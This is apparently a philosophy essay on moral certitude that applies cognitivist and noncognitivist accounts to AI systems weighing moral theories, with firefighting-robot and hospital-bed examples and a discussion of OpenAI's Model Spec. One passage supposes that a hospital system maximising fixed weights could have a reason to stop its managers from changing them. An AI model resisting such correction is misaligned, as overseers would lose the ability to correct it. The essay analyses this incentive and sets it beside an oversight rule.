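Moral judgements were significantly closer to adding up than desires were, and didn't differ significantly from beliefs. The data were about 9.6 times more likely under the hypothesis that moral judgements resemble beliefs than under the hypothesis that they resemble desires. But a direct test of the resemblance to beliefs was inconclusive, so the study gives better evidence that moral judgements differ from ordinary desires than that they match beliefs.

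The study may not have measured certitude. Its moral question was "To what extent do you deem it appropriate" to act in a given way. The Hebrew word for "appropriate" has a moral sense, as Cohen and colleagues point out, but an answer of 70 could still mean either that someone is fairly sure the act is right or that she is certain it is fairly good. Smith's argument depends on distinguishing the two.

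Average ratings can also add up to 100 when no individual's ratings do. Suppose one person would give 80 to admitting the refugees and 60 to sending them back, and another would give 40 and 20. Their totals are 140 and 60, but the averages are 60 and 40, which add up to 100. Because each participant rated only one option, the design can't rule this out. And when there are only two options, someone who sees them as opposites will tend to put one slider as far right of the midpoint as she would put the other left of it, so her ratings would total about 100. Dilemmas with three options would be a harder test. The third study's questionnaire included three such dilemmas, but the paper doesn't analyse the answers.

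In that third study, 717 participants considered 21 moral dilemmas. What people wanted to happen correlated with what they thought appropriate, but what they believed would happen correlated with neither. Desires about these dilemmas also came significantly closer to adding up as probabilities must than the desires about everyday matters in the first two studies. Cohen and colleagues had predicted this difference because they assumed that people want something roughly to the extent that they judge it morally right. They think that all noncognitivists, including those who explain certitude as belief in a non-moral claim, will find this connection between desire and moral judgment harder to explain than cognitivists do.

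The result may suit some noncognitivists. If moral judgements are a kind of desire, it is unsurprising that people's desires about moral questions accompany those judgements and share their structure. The result also weakens the inference from the second study, because if desires about moral questions can roughly add up, the fact that moral judgements do too doesn't show that those judgements are beliefs. Cohen and colleagues claim only to have found two regularities that any account of moral certitude should explain, not to have refuted noncognitivism.

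## What the accounts imply for AI systems that act under moral uncertainty

Some AI researchers have used moral credences in their designs. They give a system several moral theories and assign each a number that determines how much it influences what the system does. A designer can set one of these numbers to 0.6 without having any view about metaethics, but the accounts of moral confidence differ on what the 0.6 would represent, and so on what should raise or lower it.

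### A robot in a burning hospital

Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, describe FROBO, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital. FROBO can deal with only one of two fires. One room contains a large stock of insulin. The country is under military blockade, and many diabetics may die without the insulin if the blockade continues. The other room contains an unconscious patient who will die unless FROBO goes in.

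FROBO's program contains two moral theories. Utilitarianism favours saving the most people, which by FROBO's calculation means saving the insulin. A deontological rule requires FROBO to fight fires wherever someone is in immediate danger, which favours the patient. The starting credences are 0.6 for utilitarianism and 0.4 for the rule.

The program then adjusts these numbers to the situation. FROBO has little time and computing power, so its forecast about the blockade is unreliable, and the utilitarian rating of the left room depends on that forecast. Szabo and Modgil therefore give this rating a reliability of 0.1 and all the others a reliability of 1. One of their two methods multiplies each credence by the reliability and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For the left room, the multiplication gives 0.06 and 0.4, which are rescaled to 0.13 and 0.87. For the right room, the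 credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4.

Finally, the program works out the expected choiceworthiness of each room, using that room's credences.

| | Left room (insulin) | Right room (patient) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Utilitarianism: credence × rating | 0.13 × 1 | 0.6 × 0 |
| Deontology: credence × rating | 0.87 × 0 | 0.4 × 3 |
| Total | 0.13 | 1.2 |

FROBO saves the patient. It would have done so without the adjustment, since the left room would then have scored only 0.6.

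In another of their examples, the adjustment does change the choice. The two theories are act utilitarianism, which always requires calculating consequences, and a two-level theory, which requires calculation only where it has no rule to apply. Act utilitarianism rates the left room 1 and the right room 0, while the two-level theory rates them 4 and 3. FROBO's computing power is so limited that every rating has a reliability of 0.1, except the two-level theory's rating of the right room, which needs only a rule about saving lives. The credences for the left room stay at 0.6 and 0.4, so it scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2. For the right room they become 0.13 and 0.87, so it scores 0.87 × 3 = 2.61. FROBO therefore goes right, although both theories rate the left room higher.

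Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of such methods can give this result. They don't regard it as a fault, and compare it to Simpson's paradox. The University of California, Berkeley once admitted a smaller share of women than of men overall, even though many departments admitted a larger share of women, because women more often applied to departments that were hard to get into.

### One person's confidence or a population's opinions

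Szabo and Modgil mainly use credences to represent the share of people who endorse each theory, though they mention in a footnote that the same numbers could express one person's confidence. But if 60 per cent of a population are utilitarians and everyone is certain of their own view, the 0.6 represents disagreement even though nobody is uncertain.

MacAskill and colleagues, whose framework Szabo and Modgil adapt, treat a credence as a degree of belief. On that reading, the last result is hard to defend. FROBO can't be 0.6 confident of act utilitarianism when it considers the insulin and 0.13 confident when it considers the patient, because the theory is the same in both cases. If FROBO used the same pair of credences for both, the left room would score exactly 1 higher, since each theory rates it 1 higher.

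A driverless car case raises the same difficulty. In a simulation, people judge that the car should swerve into a tunnel wall, probably killing its passenger, to avoid killing three pedestrians. The real tunnel is wide enough for the car to slide along the wall instead, which might injure the passenger and seriously injure one pedestrian. Szabo and Modgil suggest that this option should lower the credence in the utilitarian instruction to swerve sharply, because morality no longer strictly requires the passenger's sacrifice. But the tunnel's width isn't evidence against utilitarianism, and it doesn't change how many people are utilitarians.

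A cognitivist would give FROBO a probability that the blockade will continue. If that probability fell, the utilitarian rating of the left room would fall too, but the credence in utilitarianism would stay at 0.6. Szabo and Modgil's adjusted credences instead combine confidence in a theory with confidence in a calculation. Szabo and Modgil don't claim that agents ought to adjust their credences in exactly these ways. The adjusted numbers make better sense as measures of how far it is appropriate to rely on a theory in a given situation.

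The choice of reading also affects what counts as a malfunction. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot, FROBO, in a burning block of flats. A collapsed person is in the room on the right, and there is a 50 per cent chance that four residents are in the room on the left. Under utilitarianism, going left has a value of −1 and going right −2. Under deontology, the values are −10,000 and −1,000. Nearly everyone with a stake in the robot's behaviour is a utilitarian, so the credence is 0.99 in utilitarianism and 0.01 in deontology. Going left scores 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−10,000) = −100.99, and going right scores −11.98, so going right wins even though only deontology, with 1 per cent of the credence, favours it.

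Szabo and colleagues call this fanaticism and object that it undermines the democratic reason for including several theories. One of their alternatives ranks options by the weighted median of the ratings the theories give them. Here the median is the utilitarian rating, so FROBO would go left.

Their complaint is good if the 0.01 is a share of the population, because a tiny minority has then overruled everyone else. But if it is a degree of belief, nobody has been overruled, and a low probability can still be reason enough to act. Julia should slow down at the blind corner even if there is only a 1 per cent chance that someone is crossing. MacAskill and colleagues think fanaticism is also a problem for a single morally uncertain person, and they may be right, but that objection can't rest on majority rule.

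### What would make the numbers change

If FROBO's numbers are degrees of belief, they should respond to moral evidence, such as a good argument or the opinion of someone who has thought hard about the question. FROBO adjusts them in response to the situation, not to such evidence, and would start from 0.6 and 0.4 again at the next fire. A designer would have to add a rule for learning from argument.

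If a survey finds that 60 per cent of people endorse utilitarianism, that may be some reason to believe it, but how strong a reason depends on how they came to endorse it. The evidence would be much weaker if most of them had copied one teacher.

On Lenman's account, the 0.6 would be an estimate of what people would want if they were better informed and thought more clearly. A system could learn about this as it learns about other facts. Its designers might give a thousand people the best arguments on both sides of a question, record how their opinions changed, and train the system to predict what others would think after hearing the same arguments. They could then check the predictions, which is an attraction of this reading.

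Suppose the system becomes 0.99 certain that well-informed people would give a scarce drug to the youngest patient. That probability leaves almost no room for doubt, and the system has nowhere else to record the possibility that well-informed people might be wrong. The main objection to Lenman's account of people therefore describes a limitation of the system. The designers would also have to choose whose improved selves to consult, and Gloor's point that reflection may not lead everyone to the same result would apply to any group they chose.

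Ridge wrote about people, but his betting account extends easily to machines. If a credence is a pattern in what someone would risk, a designer can look for that pattern in what a system does, and the number stored in the program might not be the system's credence. For example, FROBO's program stores 0.6 for utilitarianism but uses 0.13 when it scores the insulin. A betting theorist would infer FROBO's credence from its choices rather than from the stored number.

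However, a robot's ordinary choices, like those of Sartre's student, don't show its credences and ratings separately, because they depend only on each credence multiplied by its rating. Only a gamble on which theory is correct could separate the two numbers.

Gambles on moral claims are slightly easier to run with machines than with people, because a designer can offer each gamble to a fresh copy of the program so that one offer doesn't affect the response to the next. Copying doesn't help if the offer itself changes the copy's credence in the claim. The copy must also still expect the payoff to depend on the claim.

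A more awkward consequence of Sepielli's account is that anything that strengthens a system's attitude also makes the system more certain, because the account treats certitude as the strength of an attitude. The demon who rewards people for their attitudes was a far-fetched example, but developers routinely train AI systems by rewarding some responses more than others. Suppose they train a system to oppose lying more strongly, without giving it any new reason to think that lying is wrong. On Sepielli's account, the system becomes more certain that lying is wrong. A cognitivist can treat how certain the system is as a separate question from how strongly it opposes lying.

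Robinson and Steele's analogy suggests reading the numbers as weights on several objectives. This reading suits a population's opinions well, since 0.6 and 0.4 could be the weights in a compromise between utilitarians and deontologists. Weights can also sensibly vary with the situation. A council might care less about noise when choosing a site for an ambulance station than when choosing one for a hospice.

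If the designers had miscounted the survey, they could correct the weights, perhaps to 0.55, but they would be correcting a mistake about what people think. It is unclear what it would mean for an accurately recorded compromise to be morally mistaken, because the program doesn't represent any moral question that the weights could get wrong.

Szabo and Modgil also discuss PAL, a language model that helps plan holidays, in an example that shows how easily weights and beliefs can be confused. Sally asks PAL about the carbon footprints of two trips and prefers Malaga on that basis. PAL reminds her that she has usually favoured good-value hotels, which counts in favour of Lanzarote. She replies that sustainability matters more this time, because the weather will be lovely and she will hardly be in the hotel.

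Szabo and Modgil describe Sally as having more credence in the consequentialist preference in this context, and PAL learns this for future use. But Sally has noticed that a good hotel would do less for her on this trip, and she is still just as sure that value for money matters. If PAL recorded her reply as greater confidence in consequentialism, it might wrongly apply that confidence when she next asked whether to break a promise.

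### Two systems that choose alike

Suppose two hospitals use software to recommend who should get the last intensive-care bed. One patient is young and would gain many years of life, and the other is older and has waited longer. Each program contains a benefit view, which favours whoever would gain most, and an equal-claims view, which favours whoever has waited longest.

| | Number | Bed to the younger patient | Bed to the older patient |
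| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benefit view | 0.6 | 10 | 4 |
| Equal-claims view | 0.4 | 2 | 8 |
| Weighted total | | 6.8 | 5.6 |

Both systems recommend the younger patient. They also respond to facts in the same way. If a scan shows she has only months to live, both lower her rating of 10 and may change their recommendation.

At the first hospital, the system's credences are estimates of how likely each view is to be correct, and the system treats the hospital's ethics committee as a fairly good guide. It gives the committee a 0.8 probability of supporting the equal-claims view if that view is correct, and a 0.3 probability if it isn't. After discussing the case, the committee supports the equal-claims view. The system's credence in that view then rises from 0.4 to (0.4 × 0.8) ÷ (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.64. The younger patient's total is now 0.36 × 10 + 0.64 × 2 = 4.88, and the older patient's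 is 0.36 × 4 + 0.64 × 8 = 6.56, so the system changes its recommendation from the younger patient to the older one.

At the second hospital, the numbers are weights that the managers fixed after consulting staff and patients. The committee's opinion contains no new facts about either patient, so the totals stay at 6.8 and 5.6, and the system still recommends the younger one.

The systems differ even before the committee meets, because the second gains nothing by asking for advice. The first can calculate that asking is worthwhile. It assigns probability 0.5 to the committee supporting each view. Support for the equal-claims view would make the better option worth 6.56. Support for the benefit view would raise the system's credence in that view to 0.84, making the better option worth 8.72. The average is 7.64, compared with 6.8 for deciding at once, so the system should wait for advice if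 the delay would reduce the expected value by less than 0.84. Ramsey's traveller reasoned in the same way when he considered walking across a field to ask for directions.

If the managers of the second hospital changed its weights to 0.36 and 0.64, the system would recommend the older patient. By the old weights, that recommendation is worth 5.6, while the current one is worth 6.8. A system that tried to maximise the total under its present weights, and could influence the managers, would therefore have a reason to prevent the change. The first system has no such reason to avoid good advice, though it would have a reason to avoid an arbitrary change to its credences. Szabo and Modgil don't draw these conclusions, which follow from applying the two readings to the same numbers.

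A single decision wouldn't show which kind of system a hospital had. If the first system treated the committee as no more reliable than a coin toss, its credences wouldn't change, and it would behave like the second. The managers could also instruct the second system to adopt whatever weights the committee recommended, but it would then follow a careless committee as readily as a careful one. A noncognitivist who wanted weights to represent moral uncertainty would have to explain why a better adviser should change the weights more, without saying that the adviser is more likely to be right about morality.

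### What developers ask of their models

The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave, deals with conflicting instructions by ranking their sources, with OpenAI above developers and developers above users, rather than by putting numbers on moral theories. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. OpenAI says it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society.

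OpenAI also doubts that more intelligent models could do without such guidance. It says intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where success is objective, but "does not tell you what tradeoffs to make" in ethics. A noncognitivist could agree, since this makes moral disagreement sound like a difference in priorities. A cognitivist could agree too, because intelligent people can be blind to moral truths. OpenAI adds that models often face questions with no morally correct answer on which everyone can agree. This is true whether there is no correct answer or there is one that people dispute. The talk of trade-offs, which people should be able to debate and revise, fits the weights reading best but doesn't commit OpenAI to it.

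OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which introduced the October 2026 revision, says that models need to understand human values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, points out that these values often conflict. Choosing between them resembles the council's problem of where to put its hospital, although OpenAI doesn't give the values numerical weights.

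In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI comes close to Lenman's idea of an improved self. It says the model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information or to a chance to think more carefully. The model can point out, for example, that someone about to send an angry email might regret it on reflection, but it should not act as though the user had already reached that conclusion. OpenAI and Lenman are both concerned with the factual question of what someone would want after reflection, but Lenman uses it to say what it is to judge something right, while OpenAI wants the model to use the answer to help the user reflect. OpenAI's reason for caution is that a model that privately decides what people really want would undermine their agency, whereas Clara worried that her improved self might be wrong.

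Mowshowitz also reports that the model must support oversight and correction, and should flag decisions it disagrees with. A hospital system that followed this rule would let the managers change its numbers, whether they were estimates or weights. The rule removes one practical danger of settled weights but leaves open what the numbers mean.

Mowshowitz describes the Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and contrasts it with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasises character and virtue. This contrast doesn't support any of the readings either, since people of excellent character disagree about metaethics.

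The reading does affect what a system can honestly say. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI's value of honesty and transparency includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. Suppose a patient's family asks the two hospital systems whether it is right to give the bed to the younger patient. The first can truthfully answer that it is unsure and thinks the benefit view is slightly more likely than not to be correct. The same answer from the second would mislead the family. It should tell them that it balances two concerns and that the managers chose the balance.
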